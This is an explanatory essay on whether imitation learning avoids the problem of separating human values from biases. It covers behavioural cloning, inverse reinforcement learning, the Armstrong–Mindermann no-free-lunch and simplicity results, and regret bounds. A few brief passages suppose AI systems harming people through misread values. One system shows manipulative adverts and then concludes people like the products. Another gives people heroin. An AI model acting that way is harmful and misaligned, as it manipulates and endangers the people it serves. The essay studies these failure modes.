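# Does copying human behaviour avoid having to separate human values from human biases?

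## What is the difference between copying people and learning what they value?

An artificial agent can learn from human behaviour in two broad ways. In imitation learning, it learns to act as a person does. In value learning, it infers what the person wants and then acts to achieve it. The difference matters mainly because people often don't do what serves them best, so an agent that copies a person can act quite differently from one that pursues what the person values.

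### Policies and rewards

Both methods use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it may face. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. A policy can fix a single action for each state or be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

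A reward function represents what an agent values as numbers. It gives a score to each action in each situation. The agent aims for a high total over time, so a sensible agent will accept a low score now if doing so raises the total.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a small example that shows the difference between a policy and a reward function. A shop has room for two units of an item. Each day the shopkeeper decides how many to order, and then customers ask for none (probability 0.1), one (0.7) or two (0.2). Each unit ordered costs 1, and any mismatch between stock and demand costs the square of the difference, so two unsold units cost 4. Over three days, the cheapest policy is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. The reward function is the negative of these costs. Someone watching the shop can see the shopkeeper follow the policy but can't see the costs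 behind it.

### Copying the policy

An imitation learner starts from demonstrations, which in the simplest case are situations paired with the actions a person took in them. Behavioural cloning, the most direct method, applies ordinary supervised learning to these pairs, like teaching a program to label photographs. The situation is the input and the person's action is the correct label. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the method to the late 1980s and to systems such as ALVINN, which turned visual input directly into driving commands.

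Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the training objective in a few steps. The imitator's policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. If the demonstrated pairs are independent of each other, the probability that this policy would have produced all of the person's actions is the product of the separate probabilities π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ). Training should make that product as large as possible. Long products of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best θ where it was. A change of sign then gives a quantity to minimise:

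Loss(θ) = − Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

Each demonstration adds a penalty, which is larger when the imitator gave the person's action a lower probability. A probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Suppose the person turned left in 70 out of 100 demonstrations of the same situation. The total penalty is then lowest when the imitator also turns left 70 per cent of the time, whether or not turning left was a good idea. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and that even a perfect imitation reproduces this.

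### Inferring the reward function

The usual technique for value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or samples of it, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, is an early treatment. Part of the motive was practical, as Abbeel and Ng illustrate with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another, and easier to watch someone who already drives well. They assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their algorithm uses the driver's behaviour to learn the task.

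The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, give the inference in its Bayesian form:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

P(R) is how plausible a reward function R was before seeing the data. Each further factor is the probability that an agent with that reward function would have done what the person did. This shifts probability towards reward functions that make the observed actions likely and away from the rest. The learner then settles on a reward function and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise it.

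Both formulas multiply the probabilities of human actions, but they calculate those probabilities differently. Behavioural cloning can use any policy that fits the observed actions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an assumption about how a person with given values would act, and the standard assumption is that they take the best action, apart from some random slips. Any human error that this assumption leaves out ends up in the estimate of what the person values.

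Inferring what people value from their behaviour is difficult even when they make no errors. Ng and Russell found that many different reward functions typically make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidate reward functions, they proposed a heuristic of preferring those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

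### Why many researchers preferred to infer values

One attraction of learning values is that the learner might do better than its teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that agents trained to mimic an expert are generally not designed to outperform that expert. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a review of self-driving methods, lists the same limitation, along with imitation's tendency to pass on the expert's inaccuracies. A system that has the expert's reward function can search for policies the expert never tried. Even a driver who wants a smooth ride but corners clumsily shows something about what good cornering would be.

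A reward function is also attractive because it can transfer to new environments. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), crediting Russell, explains that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a clone that copies the expert wherever the expert has been and acts at random everywhere else, and finds that it can behave meaninglessly in a new environment. This is a weak form of cloning, since a neural network will usually extrapolate somehow rather than act at random.

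The same point applies to the shop if it moves to a street where three customers come every day. A clone of the old shopkeeper still orders one unit when the shelf is empty, which costs 1 for the unit and 4 for the mismatch, a total of 5. A system that knew the costs would recalculate the plan and order two units, for a total of 3.

But it would have to know the costs, and these can't be fully worked out from watching the old shop. Suppose an observer knows everything except the price of a unit, and the shopkeeper plans one day at a time. His rule is the best one in the old street at any price from 0 up to 1.2. In a new street where exactly two customers come every day, he should order two units when his shelf is empty if the price is below 1, but only one if it is above 1. His whole record in the old street is compatible with either price.

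*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. For a wide class of assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, nobody can guarantee that a reward function learned in one environment will lead to the right behaviour in another, even when the two are very similar. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more hopeful because they let the learner watch the expert in several environments. They report earlier work showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. (In the shop, watching the owner in the two-customer street would settle whether the price is above or below 1.) By choosing the environments deliberately, they learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other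 methods needed. Their main results assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of that. So the argument from transfer is good, provided that the demonstrations are varied and the learner has a roughly correct idea of how rational the demonstrator is.

The task also matters. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests asking whether the reward or the policy describes the desired behaviour more simply. For a four-legged robot choosing its footsteps, a learned reward carries over to new terrain. But for handling objects, it is often hard even to say which features of the scene the reward should depend on.

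AI safety researchers had larger hopes for inverse reinforcement learning. Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as the most prominent advocate of using it to teach human values to machines, including machines much more powerful than any person. Such machines would face tasks that no human has demonstrated, so both attractions would matter a lot. Human values are also much harder to infer than the price of stock, because people's mistakes are not all random.

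### Bias and noise

Noise is random error, and it averages out. A driver's hand trembles to the left about as often as to the right, so the driver's average path over a thousand corners is close to the intended one. A bias is a systematic departure from what would serve the person's own values. If the driver always brakes too late, the average braking point will be too late however many corners are included.

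Present bias, the habit of giving too much weight to whatever is happening now, is a familiar case. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing takes one day, and the tedium counts as −10 points. The finished paper brings her 30 points if she writes it on the first day, and one point less for each day she delays. She gives everything in the future half its weight, including the benefit of the paper, which always comes after the day she writes it. On the first morning, writing today feels worth −10 + 15 = 5 points, while writing tomorrow feels worth half of (29 − 10), or 9.5. So she waits, intending to write tomorrow. The same thing happens every morning until the ninth, when she can't delay any longer. Writing then feels worth −10 + 11 = 1 point, so she does it. By her own undiscounted figures she ends up with 12 points, when she could have had 20.

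Steinhardt and Evans ran inverse reinforcement learning on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who put off writing a paper until the last possible day. They fixed how unpleasant the work was and used two models to estimate how much she wanted the paper finished. The first model allowed only for random mistakes. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the paper, since a rational person who cared would have written it on the first day. When she finally wrote it, the model treated the whole sequence as very noisy, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. The second model also allowed for the possibility that Alice discounts the future in a present-biased way, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care. It did better on the same behaviour because the researchers had built a human bias into it.

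An assistant built on the first model might, after a week, help Alice enjoy her free time, while one built on the second might get her to start the paper on the first morning. An imitator would wait eight days and write the paper on the ninth, as Alice does. Training it would never require an estimate of how much she wanted the paper done.

Procrastination is a mild case because psychologists have a good theory of it. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it both predict his behaviour well in a wide range of real and hypothetical circumstances. People choose between the two theories by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is difficult to turn into formal assumptions. A theorem published in 2018 shows that, without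 some such assumptions, no amount of behaviour can determine which theory is right.

Unlike an imitator, a value learner has to decide which of a person's actions were mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether skipping this step is an advantage. An imitator avoids the risk of judging wrongly, but it copies the mistakes along with everything else and may have no way to identify them later.

The dispute concerns existing systems as well as proposals. A language model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people, which is a form of imitation learning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the sum of negative logarithms given above. Developers then train the model further by other means, including human ratings of its answers and rewards for solving problems whose solutions a program can check, so the finished model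 is only partly an imitator.

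## Why can't values be read off the behaviour of an irrational person?

Suppose a person saves money in ordinary months and spends it in months when they see an advert. Even an AI that can predict every purchase can't tell from this behaviour whether they want the things they buy. They may value saving and be misled by the adverts, or they may like the advertised goods and be glad to hear about them. An AI that assumed the person was perfectly rational would have to conclude that they like the goods. If it allows for mistakes, it has to work out two unknowns, the person's values and how they act on them, from their behaviour alone.

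Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's behaviour isn't enough to separate their values from their biases. They proved that any values are consistent with any behaviour, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described the underlying problem, as Armstrong (2016) acknowledged in the comments on his post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*.

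### Planners and decompositions

Here the person's policy π is never random, and the scores in the reward function R run from −1 to 1. The planner p takes a reward function as input and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a procrastinator's planner returns one that puts things off. All of a person's habits, blind spots and miscalculations belong to the planner, so R contains only what they value.

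A pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy if

p(R) = π

In other words, someone with those values and that planner would act exactly as this person does. Armstrong and Mindermann make the AI's job as easy as they can by assuming it already knows the policy and the environment perfectly. It knows what the person would do even in states that never come up, so watching for longer would add nothing. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, also lets the AI study the wiring of the person's brain.

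The saver has two states, ordinary months and advert months, and two actions. Here are four decompositions of the saver's behaviour, with 1 for the action the saver wants and −1 for the other.

| Reading | Values in ordinary months | Values in advert months | Planner | Best policy by those values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled saver | save 1, spend −1 | save 1, spend −1 | takes the best action in ordinary months and the worst after an advert | always save |
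| Contented shopper | save 1, spend −1 | save −1, spend 1 | always takes the best action | save, but spend after an advert |
| Constant blunderer | save −1, spend 1 | save 1, spend −1 | always takes the worst action | spend, but save after an advert |
| Reflexes only | save 0, spend 0 | save 0, spend 0 | ignores the scores, and saves or spends out of reflex | any policy |

All four predict the same purchases, but they call for different kinds of help. An AI that believed the person was a misled saver would hide the adverts. If it believed they were a contented shopper, it would leave the adverts alone or look for more. If it believed they were a constant blunderer, it would try to reverse every decision, and if it believed they had only reflexes, it would have no reason to do anything. The choice between them also matters outside toy examples. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system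 may show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the resulting purchases that they really like the products.

### Any values fit any behaviour

The theorem is this: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. They also show that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. So a person's behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce that behaviour.

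The planner in the proof ignores values entirely, but planners that respond to values can also produce the same behaviour from different values. A fairly plausible example is a timid spender, who would be happier spending every month but is too anxious to do so until an advert reassures them. This person's values are the exact opposite of the misled saver's, yet both save and spend in the same months.

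This problem is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, which an observer can reduce by watching a rational agent in more environments. More observations may not help with an irrational planner, because it can be irrational in the new environments too. One commenter on Armstrong's 2016 post gave the example that people might like apples, or might not like them but act as if they did because of some irrationality.

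The gap also appears in the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning. To calculate how likely the person's behaviour is under given values, one has to add up over all the possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

P(p) is how plausible each planner was before anyone looked at the data. The designer has to choose this number because it can't be inferred from behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans did so when they allowed one of their models to treat Alice as present-biased. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without a further premise.

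Knowing the planner would remove most of the difficulty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through the case of an expert who chooses better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula, in an environment the observer understands. The expert's behaviour then determines the reward function, except for what the note calls a potential. This works like a bonus for entering a state that the agent has to pay back on leaving it, so it makes no difference to what the agent should do. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the comparison in terms of information: a planner and a reward function together contain more information than the policy does, but someone who knew the policy and the planner could work out the reward function. (Because of the potential, "work out" is slightly too strong.)

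### How much an AI could lose

Even if an AI can't find the right reward function, it might hope to choose a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Regret measures how far it falls short:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R, and V*(R) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could achieve under R. The regret of π under R is the difference, V*(R) − V(π, R). Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

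The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst possible total, m. Suppose the AI's policy collects V under R, so its regret is M − V. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best and collects −m, while the AI's policy collects −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

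Suppose the AI takes over the saver's finances for twelve months, and each month's decision scores 1 or −1. At worst, it gets every month wrong and scores −12 when it could have scored 12, a regret of 24. Saving every month risks this, since the person may have wanted to spend every month. By the theorem, the AI can't guarantee a regret below 12. It can guarantee 12 by tossing a coin each month, because its expected score is then zero whatever the person wants.

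Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent that observes rewards through an unreliable channel. Their example is a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives it the maximum reading. Without further information, the robot has as much reason to suspect the reward it gets from baking cakes as it does the shower reading. An AI that learns from behaviour is in the same position if it knows nothing about the person's planner.

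The bound is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including many that no human has ever had. It also doesn't depend on how the AI chose its policy. It applies equally to an AI that infers values, one that copies the person, and one that does nothing, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them over the others. It does show that an AI can't make up for its ignorance of the planner by choosing its policy cautiously.

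### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Results of this type are called No Free Lunch theorems, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Science relies on this preference because any set of observations also fits endless absurd explanations. The same preference might rule out explanations in which a person constantly blunders or has no values. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

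They build three decompositions that any policy has. They call these pairs degenerate, and the saver's contented shopper, constant blunderer and reflexes are examples.

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever goes in, and the reward function that goes with it is zero everywhere. These are the reflexes.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest score right now. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that π would take and 0 to anything else, so it rewards the person for doing whatever they did. This is the contented shopper (the table uses −1 instead of 0, but the same action wins).
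- The last pair reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The planner takes the action with the lowest score, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. This is the constant blunderer.

According to Proposition 7 of the paper, these pairs are among the simplest possible decompositions. Given any decomposition, a short program can run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, so no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the contented shopper, those lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then pick the action with the highest reward.

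The formal version goes as follows. K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, in some programming language. The language is "c-reasonable" if converting any decomposition into a degenerate one, or reversing the signs of both its parts, never adds more than c to that length. Let (p, R) be the simplest decomposition of π. Converting it into the indifferent pair costs at most c, so

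K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

and the same holds for the other two.

Proposition 8 concerns the sensible decomposition, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and mistakes. The planner −p reverses the sign of every score and then does what p would do. If (p, R) gives the policy π, then (−p, −R) does too, because the two reversals cancel. In a c-reasonable language, the programs for these pairs differ in length by at most c. The misled saver and the timid spender are a pair of this kind, so simplicity gives hardly any reason to choose between them, even though each month one wants to save and the other wants to spend.

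In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a measure of simplicity that also counted running time would not solve the problem. Such a measure would penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to consult the policy again for each action it considers. But the indifferent planner doesn't have this delay, and one can speed up the greedy planner by letting it read the reward function's code, detect that the code is a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy directly. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated. A pair could satisfy this rule if its planner used reflexes in some states and acted greedily in the rest.

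### Which parts are proved

Both propositions depend on the programming language. If a language used the single character 0 for the sensible decomposition and needed an enormous program for every other decomposition, simplicity would pick the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring c to be small, but they leave "small" to intuition, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Proposition 7 also follows from their definition in a single step, so its significance depends heavily on whether the definition is fair. It seems fair for ordinary programming languages, in which taking the action with the highest score needs little more than a loop and a comparison.

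Even a small difference in length can matter a lot, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit in a program halves the probability of the explanation. A pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the sensible decomposition were the simplest, Occam's razor might still find it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't the simplest, but they support this with qualitative arguments rather than a proof.

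The first argument is that a sensible decomposition of behaviour into values and biases has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to state how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy is also very complicated, since it covers everything a person would do in any situation, so the argument doesn't show that the sensible decomposition is more complicated than other decompositions.

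Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that the sensible decomposition of behaviour into values and biases contains information that the policy lacks. They cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choices are rational, sometimes with their own earlier answers. Two judges could know everything about the saver's behaviour and still disagree about which purchases were mistakes, so their answers would partly reflect the judges themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of thinking about human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating values from errors, which they call indicative but not a proof.

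The conjecture is plausible, but it could be false. If the brain used separate machinery for wants and planning, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe that machinery, and extracting the sensible decomposition would take very little extra code. Even then, the sign-reversed version would be only a few bits longer, and that difference is weak evidence for whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

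Three reviewers assessed the paper for NIPS 2018 (now NeurIPS) and disagreed considerably about how much it had shown. One complained that it made strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment involving any humans. This reviewer also thought that ambiguity in reward functions was already known, and that existing methods perform well enough despite it. Another praised the set-up for being general enough to cover most approaches to inverse reinforcement learning, and saw it as a reason to do more work on modelling irrationality.

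In the most detailed review, the reviewer said that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the No Free Lunch part and that the real contribution was the result about simplicity, but found the support for that result too loose. The submitted version derived the complexity of the sensible decomposition from a formal assumption involving a constant that might be large, and the reviewer asked for an upper limit on that constant. The reviewer raised the score because of Armstrong and Mindermann's reply. In the published version, the claim about complexity is the conjecture described above.

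Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in his introductory note to Armstrong's post. Machine learning systems use regularisation, a family of techniques that penalise complicated models during training, rather than Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. Shah wrote that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these techniques, though he took it as "suggestive" that they wouldn't be enough either.

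### Other kinds of evidence

The theorem covers evidence about what people do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem that economists face when they try to explain choices over time. Someone who never saves may be impatient, may want nothing that savings could buy, or may expect prices to soar. Economists can't infer a person's rewards, patience and beliefs all at once from behaviour alone, so they add assumptions. For example, in a game where the server scores 1 for winning and 0 for losing, they can treat the reward as known and infer the server's beliefs from how they play.

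Language model developers rely heavily on comparisons, where a person looks at two answers and picks the better one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of the choice as

η + β × Δ

Δ is how much better one answer really is, β is how closely the person attends to the difference, and η is any habit unrelated to quality, such as picking the answer on the left. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers 60 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.4. The first answer may be slightly better (β = 1, Δ = 0.4), much better in a way that few people notice (β = 0.1, Δ = 4), or no better at all (η = 0.4, Δ = 0). Xing proves that comparisons alone can't in general distinguish these cases, however many are collected. Other kinds of measurement might help. In a data set of visual judgements, response times carried information about the size of the difference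 that the choices alone didn't.

An AI could also run experiments on the person instead of only watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who chooses repeatedly among options that sometimes pay off, while an observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes 40 per cent of its failures for successes. To this user, it seems to succeed 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70 per cent of the time. They will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the observer can only guess which user it is watching.

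Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with confirmation bias who is already confident in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. With enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as it likes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the policy in the theorem already includes how the person would react to any experiment. The observer succeeds because it knows in advance what form the bias would take and that users care only about payoffs. Without those assumptions, it couldn't rule out that someone who keeps choosing a failing option enjoys choosing it.

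### How people judge one another

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, even though people work out what others want every day and often agree about it. In their view, people can do this only if they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The assumptions might come from biology, upbringing or each person's acquaintance with their own feelings. The theorem implies only that watching behaviour isn't enough to produce them.

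If we ask the saver what they value, their answer is another piece of behaviour, and we can use it only if we have a view about when people's statements reflect their values. Armstrong gives the example of someone who says at gunpoint that they are perfectly happy. An AI that assumed people were always rational would conclude that this person likes being threatened. Human listeners already have some idea of how threats affect people, so they conclude that the person is lying.

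Looking inside the person's head runs into a similar difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. Her opponent has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards. The same call serves both aims, though they are opposites. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from his behaviour. But they would first have to work out which of its unlabelled parts represent the cards and which represent his behaviour.

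The theorem doesn't settle how many assumptions are needed. One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious ones would do. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich, not for self-harm, and thought this was enough to reject the theory that people want the opposite of whatever they do, along with many other harmful theories. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurdity is easy to reject, but he worried about the vast number of wrong reward functions that would be left, many of them simpler than the right one. He argued that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written out the right reward function by hand. The commenter doubted that it would take so much, and Armstrong answered that he would need to see the constraints written down.

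The example of the saver gives some support to each of them. One plausible assumption, that people have values and don't always act against them, rules out the constant blunderer and the person with only reflexes. The misled saver, the contented shopper and the timid spender remain, and choosing among them requires a view about what adverts do to people.

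## In what sense does imitation escape the problem?

An imitator doesn't have to choose among the saver's possible values. A misled saver, a contented shopper and a timid spender would all save in ordinary months and spend after an advert. An AI that has learned to do the same has finished its task without having to work out what adverts do to people.

### Why nothing is left to identify

An AI that knows a person's policy perfectly, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann imagine, still can't tell what the person wants. A value learner in this position is stuck, but an imitator has succeeded. If (p₁, R₁) and (p₂, R₂) are both decompositions of the person's policy π, then

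p₁(R₁) = p₂(R₂) = π

so the policy to copy is the same whichever decomposition is true.

Armstrong draws a comparison with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but anyone who wants to predict an orbit can use either. Two accounts of a person's values that predict the same behaviour are likewise interchangeable for someone who only wants to predict the person, but not for an AI that will maximise one of them.

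A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example. Someone who drinks a lot of coffee may really want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it, in which case drinking it is a kind of mistake. But a theorist could equally say that people are mistaken not to take heroin, since those who try it go on to act as if they want it. Each theory can predict everything people do, given a suitable account of their irrationality. An AI that maximised the values in the second theory would give people heroin, while one that imitated people would drink coffee and not take heroin, whichever theory was right.

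*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general rule for when ambiguity matters: it is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended application. Let f(R) be the data that a demonstrator with reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the application needs to get right. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two reward functions,

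f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same test applies to decompositions. The data are the person's policy, f(p, R) = p(R). An imitator needs that policy, so f and g are the same function and the imitator passes automatically. A value learner needs the best policy for R. It fails because the misled saver and the contented shopper act alike but have different best policies.

Value learners therefore need a way to handle the remaining reward functions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* describes two common approaches. Some methods pick a compatible reward function arbitrarily and act on it. Others look for a policy that does well on average across the compatible reward functions, which requires a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each one was to begin with. The usual priors either depend on task-specific knowledge or favour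 some kinds of demonstrator over others. An imitator can skip this step as well.

An imitator can collect as much reward as a good demonstrator without finding out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) evaluates a learner by the reward it collects, not by whether its actions match the demonstrator's. Cloning the demonstrator still does well by this standard, although nobody can recover the reward function from the demonstrations alone.

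### As good as the person, and no better

The total reward an agent collects depends on what it does, and its reasons make no difference. So an imitator with exactly the person's policy has exactly the person's regret under any reward function. Writing π′ for the imitator's policy, if π′ = π then

Reg(π′, R) = Reg(π, R) for every R

Suppose an AI takes over the saver's finances, and ordinary and advert months are equally common. To keep the arithmetic simple, the action the saver wants now scores 1 and the other scores 0, instead of 1 and −1. The constant blunderer's scores are the contented shopper's with the sign reversed, so whatever the saver would have done scores −1 and the alternative scores 0. Each wrong decision then adds 1 to the regret on any reading where decisions can be right or wrong. The table shows the average monthly regret of an AI that copies the saver, one that has decided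 the person is a misled saver and always saves, and one that tosses a coin.

| What is true of the person | Copies the person | Always saves | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled saver | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contented shopper | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Constant blunderer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reflexes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid spender | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first column is also the regret of the person acting alone. If adverts mislead the saver half the time, they mislead the imitator just as often. Imitation guarantees that the imitator does exactly as well as the person, which is worth a lot if the person does well by their own values and very little otherwise.

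*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an imitating policy as one whose expected reward is at least as high as the expert's. An exact copy of the expert always meets this standard, even if the expert constantly makes mistakes.

On this scale the largest possible regret is 1 a month, so by the No Free Lunch bound every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 under some reward function. The imitator has a regret of 1 if the person is a constant blunderer, and the AI that always saves has a regret of 1 if the person is a timid spender. The coin has a lower worst-case regret than either of them, which is a good reason not to choose an assistant by its worst case over every conceivable set of values.

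A designer who knows something about adverts can do better than copying. Copying and always saving differ only in advert months, so always saving has the lower expected regret if the designer thinks purchases made after an advert are more likely than not to be mistakes. Suppose the designer gives the misled saver a probability of 0.8 and the contented shopper 0.2. Copying then has an expected regret of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and always saving has 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the true probabilities are the other way round, copying has an expected regret of 0.1 and always saving 0.4. The saver's behaviour can't show whether the designer is right, so the improvement depends entirely on an assumption about adverts. Imitation avoids the risk that this assumption is wrong, but gives up the possible improvement.

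Parity can also be stated without rewards. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and asks the demonstrator what to do less and less often as it learns. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, there is an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator acting instead. If a human driver would almost never go off a bridge, this limits the chance that the imitator will. Nobody has to say how bad going off a bridge would be, or whether the driver's other habits are sensible. But the result doesn't protect against things the demonstrator does often, such as braking too late.

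### Does copying treat every action as correct?

One objection is that imitation implicitly settles the question of values and biases, and does so in the least plausible way. An AI that maximised the contented shopper's reward function, which rewards whatever the person did, would reproduce the person's policy exactly. So an imitator acts just like a value learner that has concluded that the person never makes mistakes, which everyone agrees is false.

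The training method seems to support the objection. Behavioural cloning penalises the imitator whenever it gives the person's action a low probability, even when a different action would have served the person better.

But the same behaviour fits every other reading too. A misled saver's planner with a misled saver's values also produces the imitator's policy, as does a constant blunderer's planner with the opposite of the contented shopper's values. If producing that policy committed the imitator to the view that the person never errs, it would also commit it to the contradictory view that the person always errs. The theorem that prevents an AI from inferring values from the saver's behaviour also prevents the critic from inferring a theory of the saver from the imitator's behaviour.

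A real commitment would affect other decisions, such as whether to hide the adverts or look for more of them. The imitator does neither unless the person does. It doesn't need a theory of the adverts, because its only task is to do what the person would do next.

Some imitation methods calculate a reward function along the way, which might seem to strengthen the objection, but a designer can treat that function as a tool for producing the right behaviour. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes inverse reinforcement learning as a form of imitation that first finds a "surrogate" reward under which the expert's behaviour is the best possible, and then maximises it. Some of the methods described in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* alternate between finding a reward that best distinguishes the learner from the demonstrator and finding a new policy based on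 that reward. This reward isn't the true one, and it need not even explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

The objection does succeed against a designer who treats the surrogate reward as the person's actual values and maximises it in another setting. It also has some force against anyone who deploys an imitator as an assistant and claims to have made no judgement. Copying the person gives better results if they are a contented shopper than if they are a saver misled by adverts, and a designer who was sure that adverts mislead people would have chosen differently. But this is a judgement about which policy to run, and the designer can make it without knowing which reading of the person is true.

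### Demski's policy alignment

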